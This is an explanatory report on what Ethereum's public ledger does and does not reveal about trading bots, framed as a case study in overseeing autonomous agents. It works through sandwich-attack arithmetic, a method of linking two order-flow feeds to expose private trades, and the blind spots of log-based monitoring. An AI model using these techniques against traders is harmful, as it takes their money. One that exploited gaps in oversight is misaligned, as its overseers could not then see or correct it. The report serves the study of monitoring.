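# What blockchain records show about monitoring autonomous trading agents

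## Trading bots and the public record they leave

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, each of which holds a copy and checks new entries against the same rules. Anyone can read the whole ledger. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, also runs programs, including exchanges where people swap one digital asset for another. Many trades on these exchanges come from bots, which are programs that send transactions without a human approving each one. For every trade a bot completes, the ledger records the sender's address, the amounts and the trade's exact place in the sequence.

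Outsiders therefore have an action log for thousands of autonomous programs, which records what each one did but not its reasons, its inputs or its operator's instructions. Some of these programs take money from other traders. People can use real cases on a blockchain to try to find out how far an outsider can detect harmful, collusive or deceptive behaviour from such a log, which is a practical question for anyone who has to oversee AI agents. Below, "on-chain" means recorded on the blockchain, and "off-chain" means happening anywhere else, such as on a company-run exchange or in a private message.

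### Accounts, transactions and blocks

An Ethereum account has a balance and an address, which is a string of characters. An ordinary account is controlled by a private key, a secret number that lets whoever holds it sign instructions from that address. A contract account instead has code, called a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it and gives the same result on every computer in the network. Only an account with a key can start a transaction. A person or a program can hold the key, and their signatures look the same, so the ethereum.org page *Transactions* is imprecise when it describes such an account as managed by a human. Creating an address is free and requires no name, so one operator, meaning the person or firm in control, can hold any number of them.

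A transaction is a signed instruction that specifies the sender, the recipient and the amount of ETH (Ethereum's own currency) to move. It also includes a nonce, which numbers the account's transactions from zero, and limits on the fee. It may include input data, which select a function of a smart contract and supply its values. The network measures computation in units of gas. For each unit, the sender pays a base fee, which the protocol destroys, and a tip, which goes to the validator. *Transactions* gives the example of a plain transfer, which uses 21,000 units, at a base fee of 190 gwei (billionths of an ETH) and a tip of 10 gwei. The sender pays 0.0042 ETH, of which the protocol destroys 0.00399 and the validator receives 0.00021.

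Validators are participants who deposit ETH and take turns extending the ledger. Every 12 seconds the protocol selects one of them as the proposer, who publishes an ordered batch of transactions called a block. The order matters because the transactions run one after another, each starting from the balances the previous one left. Once the other validators have voted to finalize a block, reversing it would take an attack costing many billions of dollars.

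If any step fails in a transaction that calls a contract, the transaction "reverts", which means the network undoes all its effects but the sender still pays the gas fee. A bot can therefore chain several trades in one transaction and lose only the fee if the last trade fails.

### An exchange that is a program

A decentralised exchange (DEX) is a trading venue run by smart contracts, so its trades are public. Some early DEXs kept a list of buyers' and sellers' offers, as a stock exchange does. An automated market maker is instead a contract that holds reserves of two assets and trades from them with anyone who calls it, at a price set by a formula. Under the constant-product formula, the product of the two reserves stays the same after each trade, ignoring fees.

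Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar. The product of the reserves is 2,000,000,000, and a very small purchase would cost 2,000 USDC per ETH. If a trader pays in 100,000 USDC, the USDC reserve rises to 2,100,000. To keep the product the same, the ETH reserve must fall to 2,000,000,000 / 2,100,000 = 952.38, so the trader receives 47.62 ETH. The trader pays an average of 2,100 USDC per ETH because the purchase itself raises the price, and the next buyer starts at 2,205.

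Other people may trade in the pool after the trader sees a quote and before the purchase runs. The trader's wallet therefore attaches a slippage tolerance, the largest shortfall from the quote that the trader will accept. If the shortfall would be larger, the transaction reverts.

### From wallet to block

If the trader signs this purchase, the wallet will usually broadcast it to the network. The network's computers share it and hold it in the mempool, the public waiting area for transactions not yet in a block. Anyone with a connected computer can read it there and simulate what it will do. The wallet can instead send it directly to a builder or validator as a private transaction, which never appears in the mempool.

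Searchers are operators whose bots watch the mempool for chances to profit from the order of transactions. A bot simulates a pending purchase and works out whether a trade of its own just before or after it would be profitable. If so, the bot puts the transactions into a bundle in the order it needs. According to *Boost+* (2026), a paper on block building, searchers submit these bundles to builders with bids that specify how much of the value they will share.

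A builder is a firm that assembles transactions into a block and bids to have that block used. It draws on the mempool, private transactions and searchers' bundles, and its software searches for the combination and order that earn the most. The builder sends its block and bid to a relay, an intermediary that passes them to the proposer. At first, the proposer sees only the payment and a cryptographic commitment to the block, not the transactions inside. The full block is revealed only after the proposer's software accepts the highest bid and signs. This sequence, which ethereum.org describes in *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, protects builders and searchers, because a proposer who could read the block first could copy the profitable trades.

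Relays operate outside Ethereum's rules, and builders and proposers both have to trust them. The Glamsterdam upgrade would bring the hand-off between builder and proposer into the protocol. Its developers have set a test for 15 December 2026 but no date for the main network, as EconoTimes reported in *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

### What an outsider can read afterwards

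Once the block is on the chain, anyone can look up the purchase on a block explorer, a website that displays the ledger. The fields below come from ethereum.org's guide *Block explorers*, except for a transaction's position in its block, which comes from MetaMask's developer documentation for *eth_getTransactionReceipt*.

| Part of the record | What anyone can read |
| --- | --- |
| Transaction | identifier (hash), sender, recipient, ETH value, nonce, input data, gas limit |
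| Result | success or failure, block number, position within the block, gas used, price per unit of gas, total fee, tokens moved |
| Ordinary account | ETH balance, tokens held, every transaction that it sent or received |
| Smart contract | creator's address, creation transaction, compiled code, source code if the developer has published it, history of calls |
| Block | number, time, own hash and previous block's hash, number of transactions, size, gas used, base fee, address that received the tips, a free field for the builder |
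| Proposer | validator number, balance, status, blocks proposed, votes cast |

A transaction's recorded time is that of its block, so transactions in the same block can only be ordered by their position. The list of tokens moved comes from event logs, which are short entries that a contract writes as it runs. A pool writes one for each swap, including the amounts, and most measurement studies start from these entries. Transfers of plain ETH between contracts leave no standard log entry. Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade is due to add one, but until then analysts need special tracing tools to find these transfers.

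Input data are even harder to interpret. They are raw bytes, of which the first four identify the function being called and the rest are the values passed to it. *Transactions* decodes an example in which several known functions share the same four bytes. The reader can tell that this call is an ordinary token transfer because the contract's developer had published the source code. The operator of a profitable bot has no reason to publish its code.

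Not every copy of the ledger is complete, either. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026), people who run Ethereum's software have been able since July 2025 to delete blocks from before September 2022, to save 300 to 500 gigabytes of disk space. Those blocks remain public as long as somebody keeps an archive of them.

### Maximal extractable value

On 12 August 2014, a year before Ethereum started, a trader with the pseudonym pmcgoohan warned on Reddit that miners, who produced the blocks in Ethereum's first years, could see trades waiting in the mempool and place their own before and after them. *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a history of the subject, begins with that post.

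Five years later, in *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit that miners could take directly from smart contracts, much of it through their control over ordering. To measure part of this profit, they spent nine months running six computers with modified Ethereum software that logged pending transactions, and they matched those logs with the chain. They counted only transactions that combined several trades and left the bot with more of every asset it had touched, which gave a lower bound of just over 6 million dollars. They worried more about the reliability of the ledger than about traders' losses. If an old block contains enough extractable profit, a miner can gain by rewriting the chain from that point and taking the profit, and then no one can depend on the ledger.

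In 2022 validators replaced miners, and the M came to stand for "maximal". In current usage, maximal extractable value (MEV) is the most that anyone can gain from the production of a block, beyond the standard reward and fees, by including, excluding or reordering transactions. Mancino and Sevim give the formal version:

MEV(s₀, A) = max profit(s₀, σ), taken over all σ in Σ(A)

Here s₀ is the state of all accounts before the block, A is the set of pending actions, and Σ(A) contains every possible ordering of every subset of A. The formula gives the most that anyone could take, while measurement studies use the chain to count the smaller amount that someone actually took.

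Most ways for a bot to profit from other users' transactions involve front-running, back-running, or both. In front-running, a bot places its transaction ahead of one it has seen coming. In back-running, it places its transaction directly behind another to profit from the change that transaction makes.

Arbitrage, buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, is usually a back-run, because it follows a large trade that has just pushed one pool's price away from the others. Daian and colleagues describe one case in detail. On 15 November 2018, a user of the exchange TokenStore offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times the market rate, apparently because of a mistake in using the exchange's software. A bot outbid a rival on fees, then bought the token from another user and sold it to this one in a single transaction. It took in about 0.79 ETH, then worth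 267 dollars, and paid about 5 dollars in gas.

Liquidation is also a form of back-running. Lending contracts require borrowers to deposit collateral, and when its value falls too low relative to the debt, anyone may repay part of the loan and collect collateral at a discount, so bots race to be first. In a sandwich attack, a bot both front-runs and back-runs someone else's order, trading just before and just after it to profit from the price change it causes.

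In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) searched Ethereum's record from September 2024 to October 2026 and found 5.04 million arbitrage, sandwich and liquidation transactions from 8,516 addresses. About 2.59 million were arbitrages, and 38,225 were liquidations. Another 2.56 million were attackers' transactions in sandwiches, or nearly 1.3 million sandwiches at two transactions per attack. The fifty busiest addresses accounted for about two thirds of the total. Wu chose strict criteria that miss some cases rather than admit false ones, so the true numbers are probably higher.

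### A sandwich, worked through

In the earlier example, the pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, and a trader wants to spend 100,000 USDC. A bot sees the order in the mempool and buys first, also spending 100,000 USDC. This example ignores fees.

| Step | Paid in | Paid out | ETH in pool | USDC in pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | 1,000.00 | 2,000,000 |
| Bot buys | 100,000 USDC | 47.62 ETH | 952.38 | 2,100,000 |
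| Victim buys | 100,000 USDC | 43.29 ETH | 909.09 | 2,200,000 |
| Bot sells | 47.62 ETH | 109,502 USDC | 956.71 | 2,090,498 |

The bot ends with no ETH and 9,502 USDC more than it started with. The victim has 43.29 ETH instead of the 47.62 it would have had without the attack. The missing 4.33 ETH are still in the pool, which holds 956.71 ETH instead of 952.38, and 9,502 USDC less than it would have held. In effect, the bot has sold the victim's 4.33 ETH to the pool for 9,502 USDC.

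This works only if the victim has set a loose limit. The victim's result is one eleventh, or about 9%, worse than the quote. With any tighter tolerance, the purchase would have reverted, leaving the bot with ETH bought at a raised price. A bot therefore calculates its first trade from the victim's limit. According to *The Walls Have Ears* (2025), a study of sandwich attacks, the most profitable first trade leaves the victim with exactly the minimum they agreed to accept. With a 1% tolerance in the same pool, the bot could put in only about 10,300 USDC and would gain about 1,050.

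A pool fee of 0.3% on each payment would reduce the gain of 9,502 to roughly 8,900, and the bot still has to pay for gas and for its place in the block. On a small order, nothing may be left. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (2022) gives an example with the same fee and a 1% slippage tolerance. The victim trades 10 tokens in a pool that holds 100 of each token, and the bot puts in 0.529 tokens and makes a profit of 0.106. The paper also points out that bundles removed an old risk for the attacker by fixing the order of trades in advance. A bot that only outbid others on fees could never be sure that its two trades would land on either side of the victim's.

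A sandwich attack appears in the block as three successful swaps in one pool, with the victim's swap between the bot's two. The bot's swaps run in opposite directions and either come from one sender or pass through one contract. The block doesn't record how much the victim would have received without the attack, but anyone can calculate it by running the victim's transaction on the pool as it stood before the bot's first swap.

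### Most of these bots are not AI

Most of these bots do not use a language model to decide whose trades to sandwich, because builders order transactions within milliseconds and a call to a large model over the internet takes seconds. Wu tested this by comparing blockchain records with a list of outages at AI companies. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses that released a new trading contract fell to 0.67 of its usual level (95% interval 0.49 to 0.92). During outage hours, arbitrage by bots already in service was almost unchanged, at 0.99 of its usual level (0.96 to 1.02). People who write bots therefore appear to rely on AI to write them, but the bots run without it. The test cannot rule out bots that run a small model on their own machines, since an outage at a provider would not affect them. *EVAGE* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which language-model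 agents write and revise MEV bots offline without human help, because consulting the agents during a trade would take too long.

AI agents in the strict sense, meaning bots whose decisions come from a machine-learning model, trade on blockchains mostly where a few seconds do not matter. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 of them, each a copy of the language model Qwen3-235B trading a user's real money. For 21 days they traded twelve speculative tokens on Base, a faster network built on top of Ethereum. The label "AI agent" is unreliable, though. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) found that only three of ten prominent crypto projects advertising AI investment agents actively traded with pooled funds. Nearly all the large-scale evidence about misconduct on blockchains therefore concerns conventional programs. It applies to AI agents only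 to the extent that the difficulty of monitoring comes from reading the blockchain record rather than from the kind of program that produced it.

### The argument under test

Ethereum is "transparent by design so everything is verifiable", according to *Block explorers*. Applied to misconduct, that thought becomes an argument with three premises:

1. The record is complete: it contains every action that matters.
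2. The record identifies the actor behind each action.
3. The record shows what each action was.
4. Therefore outsiders can detect misconduct from the record.

The sandwich above is a chosen example that favors the argument. The victim's order was public, all three trades are on the chain, one address sent the outer two, and anyone can calculate the victim's loss. In other cases, any one of the three premises can fail while the other two hold. If the record is complete and legible but the addresses are anonymous, an outsider can count sandwiches but can't name who is responsible. If the addresses have names but the decisive message went through a private chat, the record will show only the part of the scheme that looks innocent. A reader who has every action and every name may still be unable to tell an attack from a coincidence of timing. Even if all three premises hold, a finding of misconduct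 requires a standard, which the ledger doesn't contain.

Such doubts date back to the first measurements. Daian and colleagues wrote in 2019 that decentralised exchanges provide "the appearance of transparency". They also collected comments that users had left on one successful bot's public explorer page. These users had found the address that profited from their mistakes, and one asked the bot, "any chance you can find it in your heart to send it back?" The explorer page was the only place they could ask, because the record showed the bot's address but not who was behind it.

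## What a fully public record leaves out

Ethereum's blocks contain every instruction that changed a balance, because any computer in the network must be able to recompute every balance from them. They don't need to contain anything else. But whether a trade was innocent can depend on how it reached the block builder, what the trader did at the same moment on another exchange, which earlier attempts failed, and whether somebody had paid for an early look at other people's orders. Researchers have to infer this information or find someone who kept a record of it.

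### How a transaction reached the block

Once a transaction is in a block, its fields look the same whether it came through the mempool or went privately to a builder. Researchers therefore look up each recorded transaction in an archive of the mempool and label it private if the archive doesn't show it before it entered the block.

Many studies use the same archive, Flashbots' *Mempool Dumpster* (2025). Flashbots is a company that makes software for the MEV market and runs its own private channels. Ethereum's rules don't require anyone to keep such an archive, and the few organisations that do are volunteers. "Private" therefore means "missing from the volunteers' files", and a gap in the files makes public transactions look private. For example, the file list for December 2025 has no entry for 2 December, so anyone who checked that day's blocks against this archive alone would label every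 transaction private.

The archives can't be perfect even in principle, because each computer holds its own copy of the mempool and the copies differ. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says, "There was never a comprehensive mempool." On an ordinary day, the differences are small. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) compared three monitoring stations in September 2025 by counting how many of the transactions needed for each block a station had seen within three seconds of the first sighting anywhere. For the median block, every station had seen all of them. The Frankfurt station missed no more than 1.45% in 98% of blocks. In the worst 1% of blocks it missed more than a tenth, and these misses fell in several consecutive blocks, probably because of a short outage. Such clusters of errors can distort counts of rare events, since one bad hour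 can cause a batch of public sandwich attacks to be mislabeled as private.

A transaction sent privately can also become public later. *An Empirical Study on Ethereum Private Transactions and the Security Implications* (2022) used two computers on two continents to check the "private" labels on Etherscan, a popular block explorer, and found some of the labelled transactions in the public mempool. The paper suggests that some may have leaked when the network discarded a block containing them.

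Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, handle the problem more carefully than most. They tracked sandwich attacks on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026, and labelled Ethereum transactions as public, private or unknown. If the archive held fewer than half the transactions they expected for an hour, they labelled that hour's missing transactions as unknown. They then checked the transactions labelled private against a second collection, internal to Flashbots, where one co-author works. The result is more reliable, but people without access to that collection can't repeat the check.

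### How much trading is private

Mancino and Rezzoli (*Sandwiched and Silent*, 2025) used Mempool Dumpster to label all Ethereum transactions from November 2024 to February 2025. The private share was 31.8% in November, 35.5% in December, 34.8% in January and 50.1% in February. They report no check for outages, so missing data could explain part of the February jump.

These averages understate how much trading is private. In Mancino and Rezzoli's counts for November and December, about 71% of ordinary swaps were private, compared with 26% of transactions that involved no trade or other MEV activity. Of the transactions that bots used for front-running, 99% were private. An outsider watching the mempool at the end of 2024 would therefore have seen almost none of the attackers' transactions before they executed, even though many of the victims' orders were visible there.

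The trend has continued. Heimbach and colleagues found that the public share of swaps fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026. The remaining 80% or more includes some swaps from hours with bad data, so the private share is somewhat smaller than that remainder. These figures cover only swaps, so they aren't comparable to the 50.1% for all transactions. A closer comparison is the 29% of ordinary swaps that were public in late 2024.

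### Attacks on private trades

People use private channels largely to avoid sandwich attacks. Mancino and Rezzoli looked for such attacks on transactions sent through those channels. They started with labels from ZeroMEV, a service that classifies transactions, and went through each block in order. They searched for a front-run followed by a back-run from the same address, with at least one victim transaction from a different sender in between. If the victim's transaction was missing from the mempool archive, they counted the attack as private.

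Researchers confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on 3,126 private transactions from November and December 2024, compared with 117,581 attacks on public ones. The victims in the private transactions lost about $409,000, with a median loss of $26.85, and the attackers made about $294,000. One address sent 1,901 of the front-runs, or about 65%, and the next busiest sent 229.

Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer private sandwiches than this, and they attribute part of the difference to outages in Mempool Dumpster that made public trades look private. They counted 30,607 on Ethereum over three years, all by seven bots. The bots' code and the history of the accounts that created them point to a single operator. This count is also biased, because it excludes bots that mostly attack public trades. Without that filter, 31 bots would have qualified. I trust both studies' findings that private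 trades get sandwiched and that a few operators do most of it, but I don't trust either study's exact count.

After a first attack on a public trade, 37.2% of the 36,205 victims sent a private transaction within 60 days. Among those who stayed active, the share was 39.5%, and by the seventh attack it had risen to about 54%. Mancino and Rezzoli interpret this as learning, but the evidence is thin because they have no comparison group of traders who escaped attack in the same months, when private use was rising anyway. People who switched had lost about as much as people who didn't. Some may not have chosen to switch. Canidio and Pahari (2025) note in *Becoming Immutable* that the popular wallet MetaMask sends transactions through a private channel by default. And since one unseen transaction is enough to count as a switch, a single outage in the archive can make people appear to have switched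 when they hadn't.

### The half of a trade that happens elsewhere

Suppose the pool from the earlier example holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, while ETH sells for 2,040 dollars on Binance, a large company-run exchange. A bot pays 19,901 USDC into the pool, receives 9.85 ETH and sells them on Binance for 20,099 dollars. Before fees, it gains 198 dollars. The chain records only the purchase, which looks the same as one by someone who wants to own ETH.

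This is called CEX-DEX arbitrage, after "centralised" and "decentralised" exchange. Mancino and Sevim cite a measurement of 132 billion dollars in trades with an off-chain half, nearly 30% of DEX volume, from Ethereum's switch to validators in September 2022 to October 2023. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) tried to work out who makes these trades and what they earn. They first picked out likely trades by requiring each transaction to pass six rules.

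| Rule | Why it helps |
| --- | --- |
| No mempool archive shows the transaction before its block | Specialist bots use private channels |
| At least one of its swaps is the first in that direction in that pool in that block | Arbitrageurs pay to trade before the price moves |
| It is not a sandwich, an on-chain arbitrage or a liquidation | These make their profit on the chain |
| It is not a back-run from an order-flow auction, where searchers bid to trade directly behind a user's private transaction | This is a different business |
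| It does not go through a contract or bot that serves the general public | Such trades probably come from ordinary customers |
| It moves no collectible token (NFT) and nets out to a swap between two tokens that both trade on a major exchange such as Binance | The second half of the trade must be possible |

The six rules selected 8,723,233 transactions between August 2023 and March 2025, and 23 searchers accounted for 99% of the volume. The first rule relies on the mempool archives, so it shares all their weaknesses. None of the rules uses evidence that a trade on Binance took place, so a firm that privately bought ETH at the top of a block and kept it would satisfy all six.

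Wu and colleagues next had to guess when each searcher made the unseen trade. For a searcher who bought an amount x of token A and paid an amount y of token B, they calculated the return from reversing the trade on Binance t seconds after the block's scheduled time:

GR(t) = (x · P_A(t) − y · P_B(t) − exchange fees) / V

P_A(t) and P_B(t) are the Binance prices in dollars at time t, and V is the size of the trade. They computed this every half second, from one second before the scheduled time to ten seconds after, and took the median over all of a searcher's trades.

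For 19 of the 23 searchers, the median return reached a peak and then fell. The study's explanation is that the price keeps moving in the searcher's favor until the searcher starts selling on Binance, and those orders then push it back. The study therefore took the peak as the time of the unseen trade. For the two largest searchers, the peak came 0.5 seconds (SCP) and 1.5 seconds (Wintermute) after the scheduled time. The remaining four searchers had flat curves with no peak to use, so the study dropped them from the estimates.

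They then applied each searcher's peak time to all of that searcher's trades. Revenue is the value of the reversed trade at that time minus the base fee, and profit is revenue minus what the searcher paid the builder. After they also removed trades that never covered their base fee, 7,203,560 arbitrages remained, with a volume of $241.7 billion and an estimated revenue of $233.8 million. Three searchers took about 73% of the revenue.

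The choice of time affects the measured gain. In the example above, suppose ETH rises to 2,045 dollars on Binance half a second after the block and drops to 2,038 after three seconds. The same purchase would then count as a gain of 247 dollars for a searcher with a peak at half a second and 178 dollars for one at three seconds.

### Which of these results an outsider can check

The size of each on-chain swap, the payment to the builder and the builder's identity are public. So if the six rules identify the right trades, the finding that volume is concentrated among a few searchers is reliable. The revenue figures are much less certain because they depend on the assumptions that the searcher reversed the whole trade, at one habitual moment, at Binance's mid-price (halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell), and without moving that price. Only the searchers and their exchanges could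 confirm any of these assumptions.

Wu and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound, mainly because large sales do move prices. Choosing the time with the highest median return also raises it. But there is some evidence of an error in the other direction. Canidio and Pahari studied two arbitrage bots during eight minutes in December 2024. A bot shouldn't pay a builder more than it expects to earn, so its offers give some indication of the price it expects off-chain. These prices were 1 to 1.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent) better than Binance's. The estimated revenue, 233.8 million dollars on a volume of 241.7 billion, is only about 9.7 basis points. If the gap held generally, it would add something like 10 to 17% to the revenue, but two bots over eight minutes are too small a sample to show that it does.

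The public record can also miss side payments. A searcher nicknamed Graves sent all its trades to one builder, Titan, and paid builders about $353,000 on estimated revenue of $173,000. The blockchain records don't show whether Graves lost money, Titan privately returned part of the payments, or the revenue estimate is wrong.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, used machine learning instead of fixed rules. They labelled the 210 highest-paying streams of transactions by hand and trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier found 322 streams whose trades appeared to have an off-chain half, 316 of them previously undocumented. Its accuracy of 92.06% measures agreement with the researchers' own labels, which they assigned without being able to see the off-chain trades.

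The same uncertainty affects claims about exclusive deals. SCP and Wintermute are integrated with the builders beaverbuild and rsync, and Wu and colleagues estimate that they pass nearly 90% of their revenue to these partners when trading in their blocks. Another large searcher, nicknamed Kayle, placed 52% of its volume in Titan's blocks and paid Titan roughly twice as much as it paid all other builders combined. That looks like a special arrangement, but the chain would look the same if Kayle had offered the same trades to other builders who then lost the auction. Wu and colleagues say that definitive evidence would have to come from relays, which also receive the losing blocks.

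### Attempts that never reached a block

One relay, Agnostic, did share its data. In *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?*, Pahari and Canidio (2025) examined all 15,097 blocks that builders submitted to it during about eight minutes on 3 December 2024, while the chain grew by 39 blocks. The submitted blocks contained 10,793 different transactions, of which 5,576 ended up on the chain. The other 5,217 did not appear there during the study period or in the ten blocks after it.

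With access to the losing blocks, researchers can split the unseen transactions into two groups. Pahari and Canidio call a transaction "private" if several builders had it, and "exclusive" if only one did.

| Transactions that reached the chain | Number | Share of fees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 4,124 | 5% |
| Private | 810 | 11% |
| Exclusive | 642 | 84% |

Three quarters of the recorded transactions were public before they were final, but they paid only a twentieth of the fees. Builders earn most from activity that was almost entirely hidden until it was final.

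Of the 5,217 transactions that disappeared, 91% were exclusive. They aren't all separate attempts, because searchers sometimes send different builders slightly different versions of one trade. When Pahari and Canidio reclassified these near-duplicates as private, the exclusive share of fees fell from 84% to 77.2%. They also found that senders who dealt with only one builder accounted for only 7 to 8.4% of the value of exclusive transactions on the chain, so an exclusive transaction may not reflect an exclusive deal.

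The sample covers only 28 auctions and, within them, 28.3% of the blocks that builders submitted to the major relays. Beaverbuild submitted 40.2% of the blocks across all relays but only 9.4% of those in the sample, so the sample is missing many transactions that only beaverbuild had.

The loss of failed attempts is a serious problem for a monitor. Canidio and Pahari, working with the same data, found that searchers' transactions almost never arrive late. Builders include them at once or discard them. An operator who tries something a hundred times and succeeds once can therefore leave a single trade on the chain, and someone reading it could not tell whether the operator had tried repeatedly or made the trade once by accident.

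About 21% of ordinary users' transactions reached the chain late, after first appearing in a losing block. About 30% of these delayed transactions had gone to just one losing builder. Twelve user transactions stayed with one builder for two or three auctions and then appeared in the public mempool, where a bot sandwiched one of them. The chain records the sandwich, but it doesn't show the delay that made it possible.

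The chain doesn't show how a swap would have turned out if another block had won, but Canidio and Pahari could also simulate this. They found that 96.7% of swaps would have succeeded in every block that contained them. For 7% of swaps, at least a third of the simulated prices were more than 1% away from the average.

Public transactions can also be left out of blocks. Outsiders can look for these omissions using mempool archives, but they can't tell from the archives why a transaction was left out. ethPandaOps' *Proposer Mempool Omissions on Mainnet* (2026) compared about 236 million mempool records with 1.29 million blocks and treats omissions as a "screening signal rather than proof of intent", partly because the builder, not the proposer, usually chose the transactions. Albrecht (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Mempool-based Transaction Auditing*, calculated that the probability of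 such comparisons leading to false accusations of censorship or reordering was above 25% in some settings. The method was 99.9% reliable for two transactions that all observers had received consistently and that were sent at least 30 seconds apart. Blocks are only 12 seconds apart, so this is little help with a sandwich inside one block.

Finally, the network sometimes discards a block after its proposer has published it, usually because it arrived too late. Anyone who received the block can then read its private transactions. Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 private swaps in 9,297 discarded blocks. Bots later sandwiched 2,875 of these swaps, including 793 that never appeared individually in the mempool. On the final chain, those 793 look like private trades that someone leaked. An observer needs the discarded blocks to see how the trades were actually exposed, and the researchers could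 recover the contents of only 65.9% of those blocks.

### Early sight of other people's trades

Some services deliberately reveal private trades, whereas a discarded block exposes them by accident. In an order-flow auction, the operator shows searchers part or all of a user's private transaction so that they can bid to back-run it, and the user gets a share of the proceeds. Searchers aren't supposed to use this information to sandwich the transaction. Heimbach and colleagues found that 62.7% of the victim transactions in attempted private sandwiches on Ethereum had passed through at least one such auction.

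The researchers describe how two partial disclosures can add up to a full one. Every transaction has an identifier, which is a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. One service, MEV-Share, publishes hints about a transaction along with a hash of its identifier, so that nobody can look it up. Another, MEVBlocker, publishes identifiers but mixes real transactions with decoys and removes sensitive details. If a user's transaction goes through both, a searcher can hash each identifier from MEVBlocker and look for a match on MEV-Share. A match shows that the transaction is real and lets the searcher combine the details from the two feeds. Of the victims that the researchers could link to an auction, 28.3% had appeared in both feeds.

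A third service, Blink, gives approved searchers the whole transaction and trusts them not to misuse it. It appears in 62.2% of the linked cases. Heimbach and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the attackers got their information from Blink, because the same transactions may have leaked elsewhere. Blink publishes no records, and the study depended on data that Flashbots supplied.

Solana, a faster blockchain, has no public mempool. Transactions usually go straight to the validators due to produce the next blocks, but traders can pay to see some of them early. *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* (Wise, 2026) reports an investigation by Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs into Everstake, a company that runs a large validator and sells a feed of pending trades for 4,000 dollars a month. According to Vacariu, Everstake pays other validators at least 10 SOL a month,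 about 1,000 dollars, to copy their incoming transactions to its servers. He traced payments from a revenue-sharing account to four validator businesses, one of which allegedly received more than 950 SOL between July and September 2026. Everstake says that it filters the feed to prevent front-running and sandwiching, and that it doesn't encourage either.

Vacariu could trace the payments because they were recorded on the chain, but the data that subscribers received was not. The payments don't show which trades a subscriber saw or what the subscriber did next. Traders, in his words, "can't tell which leaders mirror their traffic" (a leader is the validator whose turn it is to produce a block). His evidence for a paid arrangement is much stronger than his evidence for any particular attack.

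Statistics can narrow down the source of leaked orders a little. Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million sandwich attacks on Solana and checked whether they clustered around particular validators. Until March 2024, half of the attacks happened during the turns of validators with more than their share of them. After October 2025, only 2% did. By then, victims were concentrated among the users of a few trading apps, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the apps leaked orders or attracted the kinds of trade that bots prefer. The 2% figure doesn't rule out validators as a source either, because a feed that combines data from many validators need not produce a cluster around any one.

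A bot may be able to anticipate trades without a leak. On Base, Heimbach and colleagues found three wallets that sold similar amounts roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times in total. One bot bought just before these trades and sold just after them, always in separate blocks, and had probably learned their timing. Another bot on Base traded right next to its victims and matched their fees closely, even when the fees varied a lot, which suggests that it could see their orders. It was active for 16 days in August 2023, the same period in which a software fault exposed pending transactions. The researchers could connect the two because Base had published reports of the incident.

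## Recognising known kinds of trade, and how often the rules err

Blocks don't label trades as sandwiches or arbitrage, so analysts add those labels afterwards using detection rules. These rules are fixed patterns that a program compares with the recorded transactions. Every published count of sandwiches depends on such a rule, so the rule's errors carry over into the count.

### From event logs to a label

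A program first has to find the swaps. Exchanges write their event logs in different formats, so the program needs a template for each format. *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* (Chi, He and colleagues, 2024) used 44 templates, more than five times as many as two earlier studies. Recent decoders still fail to resolve some entries. Wu's decoder resolved nearly nine tenths of the swap entries, and no rule can use the rest.

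Next, the program compares the swaps with the pattern. Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, set out a rule for sandwiches in five steps:

1. Remove transactions that are complete arbitrages on their own.
2. Group the remaining swaps by block and pool.
3. Assign each transaction an actor. If it calls a custom contract, the actor is that contract. If it calls a router, a contract that passes on trades for the general public, the actor is the sending address.
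4. In each group, find three transactions in order where the first and last have the same actor and the middle one has a different actor.
5. Keep the trio if the first two swaps go in the same direction and the last goes the opposite way.

The third step prevents a common false alarm. Thousands of unrelated people trade through the same router, so if the program treated the router as the trader, one person's purchase and another's sale could look like two halves of an attack.

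A simple rule for identifying arbitrage requires at least two swaps in one transaction. Each swap after the first must spend what the previous one paid out, and the last must return the token that the first one spent. *Towards understanding Multi-Block Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* (Brachmann, 2024) reviewed 16 papers and tools and found that most use fixed rules like this one.

### Trades that break the pattern

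Swaps don't always happen in the order the money seems to flow. A flash loan lets a contract borrow and repay tokens within one transaction, so a bot can spend tokens before it has earned them. Chi and colleagues describe a profitable arbitrage of four swaps in which the third and fourth ran in reverse order, and one swap took in slightly more of a token than another had supplied. The simple rule rejects this trade for both reasons.

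A bot can also split its money across several paths. *If It Walks Like an Arbitrage* (Khayam, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) describes a bot that sent 0.0575 ETH along three parallel paths through six pools, received the same token from each, and sold it all for 0.0598 ETH. EigenPhi, a commercial service that many researchers have used as a reference, did not flag the trade. The opposite error also occurs, because someone who withdraws their own deposit gets back the asset they put in, which can look like a profitable round trip in a plain list of transfers.

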